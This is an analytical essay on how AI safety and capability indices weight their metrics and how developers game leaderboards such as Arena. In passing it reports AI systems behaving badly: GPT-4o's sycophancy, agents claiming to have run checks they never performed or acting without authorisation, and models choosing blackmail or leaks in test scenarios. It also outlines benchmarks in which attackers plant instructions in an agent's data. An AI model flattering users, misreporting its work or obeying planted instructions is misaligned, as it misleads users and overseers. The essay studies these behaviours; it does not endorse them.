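The most direct remedy is to measure safety better. If all the noise in the first example came from having too few prompts, a test four times as long would cut the noise from 4 to 1 and raise the best safety weight from 0.2 to 0.5. A test 16 times as long would raise it to 0.8. But more prompts would not reduce noise from luck in training. Evaluators also have to divide a limited budget between safety and capability tests. *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology* (2018) finds that an employer should divide measuring resources according to how much the worker is inclined to shirk each task. If developers are more inclined to skimp on safety than on coding, safety tests should get more of the money, even though capability tests give cleaner data.

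Keeping test questions secret may not always improve a benchmark. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of six competing developers and 13 benchmarks. Switching from public to private questions shrank the gap between a benchmark's score and customers' satisfaction on ten benchmarks but widened it on three. Scores on the private questions depended on a slightly different mix of skills, which sometimes happened to be the skills that developers had already built up.

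A second remedy is to separate safety work from capability work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak rewards. An AI company can apply this by not tying its safety team's pay to capability scores. The separation can't be complete, because both teams work on the same model and one can still improve capability at the expense of safety.

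For an evaluator, the case for separation is stronger than the pay analogy suggests. An employer can cut the bonus for the easy task, but the publisher of an index can't stop customers from paying for capability. Return to the second example and suppose that customers already pay the developer 1 for each point of capability. The change in safety becomes

$$\Delta S = v_S - v_C - 1,$$

where $v_S$ and $v_C$ are now the weights in the index. With no index, safety falls by 1. With an index that puts 0.5 on each metric, it still falls by 1, because the extra reward for capability cancels the reward for safety. A score for safety alone, with the same weight of 0.5, halves the fall. So if the purpose of an index is to make developers work on safety, adding capability to it can defeat that purpose even when safety has half the weight.

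The third remedy is a safety floor. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as substitutes for rewards and expect employers to rely on them where performance is hard to measure. Many offices ban personal phone calls, for example, because a ban is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of the day. Suppose that in the second example, without the customers' payments, an outside body could reliably block any model less safe than its predecessor. The best capability weight would then be 0.75. Capability would rise by 2.25, safety wouldn't fall, and the surplus would be about 1.13, compared with 0.94 under the best linear score.

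That comparison overstates the floor's advantage, because it assumes that the outside body makes no mistakes. A linear score with a noiseless safety metric would also reach 1.13. The floor does better only if checking compliance is easier than measuring safety. This is plausible for some rules, since an inspector can establish whether a company runs a classifier on questions about pathogens much more reliably than anyone can estimate how often the classifier fails. It is less plausible for a floor on a refusal rate, because the compliance check is then as noisy as the test used to measure the rate.

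### Customers, rivals and the law

A linear score has some theoretical support. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in earlier work that a linear reward is the best possible rule when a worker adjusts effort continuously and can see the results building up. But their result assumes normally distributed noise, which poorly describes a harm that happens once in 100,000 requests.

The formula also covers only one developer making one decision. Haupt and colleagues extend it to two identical developers competing for a prize, where only the winner's model gets used. Noisy metrics still deserve less weight when the prize is small. But a large prize leads both developers to put in too much effort, some of it duplicated, so the best score shifts weight towards the noisy metrics, which weakens the competition. With the numbers from the first example, the switch comes when winning is worth about 4 more than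 losing. If the difference is about 6.2, safety should get 1.6 times the weight of capability. The top place on a leaderboard brings a disproportionate share of attention and contracts, so the rule that noisy safety metrics deserve less weight may fail in the market where evaluators would apply it.

Rivalry also changes which improvements help a developer most. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who each try to win as many head-to-head comparisons as they can across several capabilities. A small gain on a metric adds most to a developer's win rate when its model is closely matched with its rivals. If it has only one rival and is 400 Elo points ahead or behind, the same gain adds about a third as much as it would if the two were level. A developer far behind on safety would therefore have little reason to start catching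 up, unless early progress took little effort. In the model it often does, because effort has diminishing returns. Arena's ratings up to September 2026 fit this, since developers improved most where they lagged, but Raman and colleagues don't claim that the leaderboard was the cause, and none of the eight categories they studied measures safety.

Developers have reasons to work on safety besides their score on an index. The simulation by Dave and colleagues includes customers, investors, journalists and a regulator, and spending on safety makes incidents less likely. After a critical incident in one run, the leading developer lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single month, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later. In the later stages, as more organisations joined the market, the simulation's benchmarks still put less weight on safety than customers needed. Dave and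 colleagues present these results as hypotheses to test, not predictions. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols.

These pressures would lead developers to give safety more weight than an index does, but more for some failures than for others. Customers can punish a developer only for failures that they notice and can trace to its model. That may be enough to deter developers from releasing a chatbot that insults people, but it protects much less against a model that helps someone make a weapon in private, because the first visible sign of that failure could be the attack.

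## Whether developers have changed their behaviour for indices and leaderboards

Carmakers changed their standard equipment after bad Euro NCAP ratings, and incentive theory predicts that AI developers will also respond to published scores. A developer can respond in three ways. It can improve what the index is meant to measure, raise the score without changing anything else, or control what the index shows by withdrawing bad results, publishing only good ones or declining to take part.

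Changes in developers' behaviour are easier to establish than their causes, because customers, journalists, rivals and legislators push developers at the same time as indices do. The best evidence that an index caused a change is a developer's own explanation of its reasons, or an action that makes little sense except as a way to raise its score. A rise in the average score is weaker evidence, since the publisher may have altered the test.

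### Votes as hidden weights

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is the leaderboard on which developers have most openly tried to rank well. Anyone can enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates each AI model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents.

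A vote of this kind is also an aggregate, because the voter weighs an answer's accuracy against its tone, length, layout and caution. Nobody publishes the weights, and the voter probably couldn't state them, so a developer who wants votes has to discover them by trial and error.

In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that combines votes with factual accuracy, which automated search agents check claim by claim. Accuracy gets 25% of the weight by default. According to Arena, most of the models that voters like best lose points as this weight rises, with Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 dropping heavily, while OpenAI's models rise or stay level. Arena also rescales the accuracy results to vary as much as the votes do, which should keep accuracy's actual influence on the ranking close to its stated weight. The default ranking doesn't include the accuracy checks.

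Expert votes also combine safety and capability with unstated weights. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 votes by more than 700 clinicians, who compared medical answers from 13 models without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on harmlessness and accuracy, with negative ratings for clinically meaningful problems. Their favourite model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS, got a negative harmlessness rating 18.0% of the time, compared with 7.2% for the runner-up, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Across the 12 models with published figures, the correlation between the preference score and this failure rate is about −0.06, so a hospital can learn almost nothing from the vote ranking about which model is less harmful.

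In the roughly 5,200 comparisons with full ratings, the clinicians voted for the answer they had rated as more harmful only 4.0% of the time. In another 42%, they gave both answers the same harmlessness rating, so something else must have decided the vote. Length, clarity and completeness predicted the votes slightly better than harmlessness and accuracy did. Elhassan and colleagues call these surface features, but the label doesn't quite fit completeness, since an answer that omits a warning sign is both incomplete and dangerous.

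They then recalculated the ranking, reversing each vote in which the clinician had rated the losing answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy. Several cautious models moved up and some persuasive ones moved down, even though this reversed at most about 6% of the fully rated comparisons. The new ranking is not a reliable measure of safety, because the models faced different cases and some had more of the difficult ones with images. But climbing the original ranking would take partly different work from climbing the new one.

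### Llama 4's two versions

Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest case of a developer raising a score without improving the product. When Meta released the model in April 2025, its head of generative AI announced that an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417 on LMArena (quoted in Willison), but the version people could download was a different model.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick did much worse elsewhere. The Decoder reported that the experimental version fell from second place to fifth when Arena applied style control, which is meant to separate an answer's content from its presentation. Arena then ranked the ordinary version, which placed 32nd according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. It ranked below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had both been available for months.

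Arena said Meta should have made clear that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (Willison, 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he explained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The leaderboard almost certainly influenced Meta's behaviour, because the company entered a model tuned for votes and released a different one. Releasing the ordinary version suggests that Meta didn't think winning votes was the same as being useful, although the tuned version could have been the better chatbot, since people preferred its answers.

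### Choosing the best of many private tests

Meta tested many model versions on Arena without publishing their results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on records of 2 million Arena comparisons and found 27 private Meta variants on the main leaderboard shortly before Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10 private variants on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. A developer could see every variant's score and publish only the best.

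Picking the highest-rated of several variants inflates a score even if the variants are identical. Suppose a developer submits several copies of one model, and each copy's rating contains an independent random error with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the highest rating is too high by about $0.56\sigma$ for two copies, $1.54\sigma$ for ten and $2.0\sigma$ for 27. Singh and colleagues tested this with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model. One got 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The margins of error imply a $\sigma$ of about 11 points, so the best of 27 copies would have rated about 22 points too high.

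Arena objected that the two copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the gap between their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise.

The two sides disagree much more about how large the advantage is in practice. Singh and colleagues report a simulated advantage of about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another, which can't both describe the same simulation. Arena replied that such numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

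Part of this disagreement disappears once luck is separated from fit. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the variants' true appeal to Arena's voters. A developer who publishes the best of $N$ variants gains, on average,

$$m_N\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}} \;+\; m_N\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}},$$

where $m_N$ is the multiplier given above (2.0 for 27 variants). The second term is luck, and Arena is right that fresh votes remove it. The first term is a real advantage with Arena's voters, so it lasts. If $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are both 10 points, the best of 27 variants gains about 28 points, and half of that is permanent.

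Arena regards the permanent part as a benefit, because private tests help developers find their best models. This is true if voters prefer what users need, but if they prefer long and confident answers for their own sake, the developer has selected for length and confidence. In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, two late candidates for a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, did about equally well on Cohere's internal tests but scored 1097 and 1059 on Arena, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may again be luck.

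Private tests also supply training data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard is not the live leaderboard but a fixed set of 500 prompts with an AI judge. But in October 2026, Arena announced that its own researchers had taken an image model, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on a live leaderboard by training it on 5 million Arena votes and explicit quality criteria. Developers can therefore train models to win votes, although public data don't show how much of any company's rating comes from such training.

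Both sides have a stake in the dispute. The paper discloses that several of its authors work for Cohere, which competes on Arena. Arena works closely with the companies it ranks, and by April 2025 it had run more than 300 pre-release tests and ranked about 400 public models.

They also disagree about whether private testing was a secret. In March 2024, LMSYS, the research group that founded the leaderboard, published a policy that let developers test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw (LMSYS, 2024). But the policy described the steps for testing one model, so a small laboratory reading it might not have guessed that a rival could test 27. After the criticism, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants.

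### What Arena changed

Arena has since closed some of these routes. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model tested before release has only a preliminary score until it receives enough new votes after release, which removes most of the luck from the final score. To get a score at launch for a model available early on Arena, a developer must also confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, a rule meant to prevent a repeat of Llama 4.

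Developers can still disclose results selectively. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result, without letting developers withdraw any, and to cap private variants at a number such as three at a time. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test multiple variants and withdraw them. The published score of the best variant should now be accurate, but readers can't see how many others were tested and withdrawn.

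Arena also began publishing a safety metric, the Alignment Index, on 8 October 2026. It covers 27 models in 90,000 real sessions with AI agents. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, the index counts unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion, such as claiming to have run checks that the agent never performed. Newer generations of models do better, but the index can't have caused that improvement because developers released the models before it existed. If the next generation also improves, the earlier trend would have to be ruled out as an explanation before crediting the index.

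A change in a leaderboard's method can also look like a change in developers' behaviour. Until September 2026, Arena's score for how well agents take direction depended on whether a model fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. A model that made more mistakes so had more chances to earn credit, as Arena acknowledges in its *Leaderboard Changelog*. Arena then began counting every turn that it can judge, so getting things right the first time now helps. Two weeks later it redefined its score for command-line errors, and many models moved although their developers had done nothing.

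### A training signal that outweighed another

The GPT-4o episode of April 2025 concerned votes inside a company. On 25 April OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, strikingly sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

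Developers train chatbots with reward signals, which score the model's answers, and the weights on these signals determine what the model learns. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The arithmetic is the same as for a published weighted average. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. If users' ratings have a weight of 20%, the candid answer's combined score is 0.2 points higher. At 30%, it is 0.2 points lower. A modest shift in weight can reverse what the model learns, even if neither signal is badly designed.

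OpenAI also weighed conflicting evidence when it decided to launch the model. Results from its standard tests looked good, as did those from a trial in which some users received the new model. A few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It later promised to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the trial data look favourable.

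This is the best-documented case of a change in weights altering a widely used model, because OpenAI itself explained it. However, OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't publish a test that isolates the effect of the new signal. No leaderboard was involved either, so the episode shows what training on approval can do, but not how often developers do it to win a ranking.

### Disclosure for the Foundation Model Transparency Index

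The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides better evidence that developers have responded usefully to an index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of openness, on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and use. They have published three editions since 2023.

| Edition | Developers scored | Average out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
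| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 |

For the first edition, the researchers used information that companies had already made public. For the second, they asked 19 developers to submit reports, and 14 agreed. On average, each of the 14 disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators. They did so in answer to the index's questions, so the index almost certainly prompted the disclosures. The new disclosures account for much of the 21-point rise.

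The rise still overstates the industry's improvement. The 2024 average excludes the five developers that declined to take part, and companies with little to disclose had the most reason to decline. When participation is voluntary, the average can rise because the worst performers stay out.

The 18-point fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. The researchers had revised the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. The changes in indicators and companies explain part of the fall, but fewer developers also prepared their own reports, which is itself a reduction in disclosure.

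Five leading companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ended up in the middle of the transparency ranking. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to lead. If so, a transparency ranking acts roughly as an informal minimum standard for them, and a company stops responding to it once its score is no longer conspicuously low.

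None of this shows that any model became safer. A company can earn a point by disclosing that it hasn't tested for something, though disclosure helps outsiders check the company's other claims.

### The AI Safety Index over four editions

The Future of Life Institute advises companies on how to raise their grades, so readers can compare its advice with what the companies did next. Here are the overall grades from all four editions of its index. A dash means the institute didn't grade the company.

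| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D− |
| xAI | D− | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− | D− |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F |

Most of the improvement came early. Anthropic's score has hardly moved since July 2025 (2.64, then 2.67 and 2.66), and OpenAI's latest downgrade, from C+ to C, reflects a fall of only 0.03 in its score. Only Meta has both avoided every downgrade and gained a grade in the newest edition.

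The low scores are too unstable to be a good record of behaviour. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47 within a year. Future of Life Institute staff advised the company in July 2025 to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how a company will handle dangerous capabilities, and it still had none in July 2026. Swings of this size may reflect changes in the evidence and the graders more than changes in the company's behaviour. Only four of the seven reviewers in 2026 had served in July 2025, and the latest edition added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

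Specific practices are a better guide than grades to whether developers have changed their behaviour. The Future of Life Institute told Meta in July 2025 to do more to assess risks and to publish the results. A year later, institute staff credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find faults) that covers catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to manipulation, misalignment and the use of models inside the company. The institute had urged every company to publish a first concrete plan for existential risks, and in that category OpenAI's grade rose from an F to a D+, Google DeepMind's from a D− to a D and Anthropic's from a D to a D+.

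These changes are consistent with companies responding to the index, but the institute's own report points to legal deadlines as another cause. It says that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached, which would have given them reason to do so even without a grade. The institute's advice alone was evidently not enough for Z.ai, which had still not published its promised framework a year after the institute asked for it in July 2025. The law isn't a complete explanation either, because Mistral, which is based in France, also lacked a full framework.

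In July 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the institute urged four rivals to do the same. But OpenAI had published the policy only after the press revealed clauses that restricted what staff could say about the company. The institute gave OpenAI credit for a change that bad publicity had already produced, though the index may have kept up the pressure on other companies.

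The leading companies have also weakened their pledges to pause development, so an index can record new documents and bug bounties while the main commitments behind them become weaker.

### Who answers the survey

Participation in the AI Safety Index has grown overall. Three of seven companies (OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI) returned the institute's survey for the July 2025 edition. Five of nine returned it for the July 2026 edition, by which time Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had joined and xAI had dropped out.

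Returning a survey is the response most plausibly caused by an index, since the survey wouldn't exist without it. Yet returning it directly earns a small fraction of the total score, and a company can answer every question without changing anything else. The larger benefit comes from evidence that reviewers would not otherwise see, especially on whistleblowing, outside testing and the use of models inside the company.

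That makes xAI's fall hard to interpret. Its score dropped from 1.23 in July 2025 to 0.65 a year later. Its governance grade fell from C− to F, and its information-sharing grade from C+ to D. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. A company that doesn't answer questions about its safety team gives reviewers less evidence, so part of the drop could be due to silence rather than worse practice. Still, giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt would reward them for withdrawing.

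There is also no good evidence that low grades drove xAI away. It had received a D in both 2025 editions and placed fourth each time. Meta scored lower both times but started to answer.

### The end of Doing Business

Country rankings have a longer record, and the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports produced all three kinds of response. The bank published them from 2003 and eventually ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Ministers liked the ranking because it was simple and a government could move up within a year or two. India's prime minister set a target of reaching the top 50, and the country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition.

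Some of the reforms behind such climbs were real, such as removing steps from the registration of a new company. But the reports mostly measured what local experts said the law required of a standard firm. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (2015), Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the legal times with how long managers said permits and imports had taken, and found that the legal times were a poor guide to what firms experienced. A government could therefore gain places by changing rules that officials didn't follow, much as a developer can publish a safety framework that doesn't bind its decisions.

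The third response went beyond selective disclosure and involved the publisher itself. In 2020 the bank suspended the reports after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. WilmerHale, a law firm the bank later hired to investigate, found that China would have fallen to 85th place in the 2018 edition, but that staff, under pressure from senior management, had altered its data until it ranked 78th, as it had the year before. At the time, the bank was negotiating a capital increase and wanted China's support. It had also been selling advice to governments that it ranked.

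The bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021. No comparable evidence exists against any AI index, but several have similar conflicts of interest. Arena runs private tests for the developers it ranks, and Artificial Analysis relied on industry partners when deciding which harms its Safety Index would cover. Both publish their formulas, which protects against some manipulation but wouldn't have exposed the changes to China's data, because those were made to the inputs.

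The bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, first appeared in 2024. It combines expert answers with surveys of firms, so it covers practice as well as law, and the bank publishes the underlying data. It scores each economy by topic and gives no overall rank.

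## Whether safety scores measure something other than capability

The choice between aggregation rules matters only if models can rank differently on safety than on capability. If the most capable model were always also the safest, an average, a floor and a vote would all put it first, and no gain in capability would have to offset a loss of safety. An index could then give safety half the weight and still reward little except capability.

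Suppose an evaluator rescales safety and capability to have the same spread, so that neither has a larger effective weight, and averages them. If the correlation between the two is $\rho$, capability alone predicts a share

$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

of the variance in the total. With no correlation, the share is 50%. At 0.8 it is 90%, so a reader who had only the capability results could reconstruct most of the ranking. At −0.8 it is 10%, because the two results largely cancel out.

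Rewarding capability twice, once directly and once through a safety score that rises with it, is sometimes justified. If a more capable model invents fewer drug interactions, it is both more useful to a hospital and less dangerous, and the hospital may reasonably count both. But the safety score in such an index gives a developer no reason to do safety work, because ordinary progress on capability raises it anyway.

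### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran the first large test of how far safety benchmarks follow capability. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, including MMLU, and rescaled each test to the same mean and spread. They then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the tests on which the models differ most. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled result on test $j$ and $v_j$ is that test's weight in the component, the model's capability score is

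$$\sum_j B_{ij}\,v_j.$$

The single capability score captured 71% of the variance in the test results. The last step was to adjust every safety metric so that higher meant safer, then calculate its Spearman correlation with the capability score. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order.

| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
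|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that a model judge prefers | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving answers that users prefer | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike across age, sex and race | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
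| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 0.40 low, and note that the capability tests have an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A stricter comparison uses the capability score itself, which captures 71% of the variance, so a typical capability test has a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.71}$, or 0.84, with it. ETHICS and TruthfulQA have correlations close to that, so across these models they behave like two more capability tests. Arena's correlation is not quite as close.

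Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to capability. That share depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Their list includes GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. GPQA has a correlation of 0.78 with capability, but few evaluators would put it in the safety half of an index. A more worrying case is one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, in which the text gives enough information to answer each question. This part has a correlation of 0.77 with capability. BBQ's makers included it as a point of comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has used it as a safety metric.

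Sometimes a different formula makes a safety score much less correlated with capability. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a model's confidence in each answer and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and the formula rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A model that is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time scores 0.09, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

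A low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety metric good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. The results of a coin toss don't correlate with capability either. A strongly negative correlation can also follow almost by definition, as with WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge on which every right answer lowers the safety score.

The tests whose scores correlate most closely with capability tend to measure what a model knows, while sycophancy and jailbreak tests measure what it does. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measuring. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents are inclined towards unsafe actions, fits the pattern. Its safety score correlates only weakly with Arena's ratings (about 0.10), and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked near the top on Arena, was among the models most inclined to act unsafely.

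### Whether the correlations belong to the tests or the models

The correlation between safety and capability scores across models depends on how developers trained the models as well as on what the safety test measures. A reader called shash42 made this objection in the comments on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a post about the findings. More capable models tend to come out later, when developers have learned more about safety, so both scores may rise together without one causing the other. If developers start removing weapons knowledge from their best models, WMDP's correlation with capability could turn positive with no change to the test. Anyone who wants a benchmark to look independent of capability can also choose a set of models that gives a low correlation.

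In reply, adamk agreed that the correlations don't show a causal link and may not hold for later models or new training methods. He defended them as a practical first step in finding out which safety problems will persist as models grow. He thought they made most sense among models trained the same way, or even within one family.

The paper's own results support the objection. In the NeurIPS conference version, Ren and colleagues compare chat models with base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Scores on a test of refusing to help with cyberattacks have a correlation with capability of −0.25 for base models and 0.55 for chat models. The correlation also depends on which capability tests are used. AdvGLUE, which alters language questions to confuse models, has a correlation of 0.71 with knowledge tests but 0.37 with mathematics tests.

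Even the sign of a safety benchmark's correlation with capability can be in doubt. MACHIAVELLI scores models on power-seeking and ethical violations in text adventure games. Its correlations with capability range from 0.46 to 0.55 in the conference version and from −0.46 to −0.53 in another version of the same paper. The sizes are so similar that someone probably reversed the direction of the metric between versions. The two versions therefore imply opposite conclusions about whether more capable models seek more power.

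Correlation also doesn't measure how much scores change, an issue that came up when another commenter, nostalgebraist, asked what the paper meant by "slope". Suppose safety scores rise from 0.80 to 0.82 as capability rises from 0.30 to 0.90, with models ranked in the same order on both. The rank correlation is 1, but the metric could still reward safety work, because safety training that took one model to 0.95 would raise its score far more than the capability gains did. Evaluators should therefore publish the spread of the safety scores as well as their correlation with capability, and name the models used to calculate both.

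### An audit of tests for AI agents

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examine similar questions about four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in its data. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The group ran the benchmarks on up to 22 models from nine developers, but only five models have AgentDojo results, too few to support a conclusion. Their capability composite averages each model's rescaled results on MMLU and GPQA.

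On R-Judge, the correlation with capability depends on how one scores the same answers. The official score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are right. It has a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model labels safe, has one of 0.16. F1 also has a serious flaw. If a share $\pi$ of the records is unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe scores

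$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}.$$

A model that labels every record unsafe would get an F1 score of 0.69, because 301 of the 571 records are unsafe. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

The other two tests can make the opposite error and reward incompetence. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, and Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models that completed all three main tests, had the highest safety score. On InjecAgent, the same model gave usable output for only 116 of 300 items. Its resistance to attacks is 74% if the unusable replies count as safe and 12% if they count as successful attacks. More capable models produced usable output more often, so counting unusable replies as safe favours weak models.

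Wang and colleagues next compared the safety scores with three outside tests. To adjust for capability, they removed the part of each ranking that the capability composite predicted and correlated what was left. The first column below shows the unadjusted correlation with capability, and the other columns show the adjusted correlations.

| Outside test | Capability | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
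|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | 0.60 | −0.09 | 0.16 | −0.23 |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks | 0.08 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.72 |

Among the adjusted figures, only the 0.72 is clearly different from zero. Even so, its 95% interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and would include zero if two models without AgentHarm results had scored well on safety. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so their agreement shows that AgentHarm measures that behaviour, but not safety in general.

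The other adjusted correlations establish very little. The interval for AgentHarm and task completion runs from −0.79 to 0.23, and with 18 models the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. The small correlations therefore do not prove that the safety scores are independent of useful skill. The adjustment is also partial, because MMLU and GPQA test knowledge, not the planning and tool use an agent needs.

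The audit is most useful as a warning about small samples. With seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of 0.5 or higher, or −0.5 or lower. An evaluator could therefore show a trade-off, or its absence, by choosing which seven models to include.

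The link between capability and blackmail also weakened with more models, from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40 (interval −0.54 to 0.22). Models with similar capability behaved very differently. On a scale where 1 means never choosing blackmail or leaks, o3-mini scored 0.99, Grok 4.3 scored 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.19. Among Anthropic's five models, the more capable ones tended to behave better, but among Mistral's four, each more capable model behaved worse. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that capability doesn't determine how a model behaves and that a safety score can provide information a capability score doesn't.

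### When capability counts against a model

WMDP's strong negative correlations raise a different problem. A model that knows more biology can do more damage if its safeguards fail, so a regulator may want capability to lower a model's score. The dashboard built around the European Union's code of practice, described in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, offers this option in its Systemic Risk Index. The index's safety score $s$ draws on 19 benchmarks covering weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The index is the weighted geometric mean of safety and lack of capability given earlier, $s^{1-w}(100-c)^{w}$, and a slider sets the weight $w$ on capability $c$.

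If model G is both safer and more capable than model H, every scoring rule that treats capability as a merit would rank G at least as high as H.

| Model | Safety $s$ | Capability $c$ | Score at $w=0.2$ | Score at $w=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 85 | 60 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| H | 60 | 20 | 63.6 | 69.3 |

At $w=0.2$, G's score is $85^{0.8} \times 40^{0.2} = 73.1$, and G leads. At $w=0.5$ it is $\sqrt{85 \times 40} = 58.3$, and H leads. The order changes when $w$ is about one third. To find the exchange rate, hold the score constant while capability rises slightly:

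$$\frac{\Delta s}{\Delta c} = \frac{w}{1-w}\cdot\frac{s}{100-c}.$$

For G at $w=0.5$, this is 85/40. Each extra point of capability takes about 2.1 points of safety to make up for.

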